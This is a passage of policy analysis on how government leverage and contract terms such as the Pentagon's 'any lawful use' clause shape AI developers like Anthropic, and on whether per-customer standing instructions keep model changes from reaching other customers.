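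Revenue from government sales also understates the government's influence in some respects. The measures against Anthropic put far more of its revenue at risk than its Pentagon agreement was worth, because contractors and other customers might also leave. Developers also need the government's goodwill on issues such as export rules and power for data centres. These pressures could lead a company to comply with a federal demand even if its sales to the government alone would not justify doing so, but their effect would be very hard to separate from that of a contract clause.

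Whether a change reaches other customers depends on how the developer makes it. If the developer retrains its main model to be more accurate, everyone gets the improvement, because maintaining two models is expensive. But a developer can also adjust a model's political answers through its standing instructions. Anthropic found that these can make an appreciable difference, and they are easy to write and can differ for each customer. Anthropic's neutrality standards apply to its Claude apps, while businesses that build products on Claude may set different ones. A vendor could therefore give federal agencies a neutral version and leave the version it sells to everyone else unchanged. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms are even less likely to spread, because they cover only what the military may do with a model.
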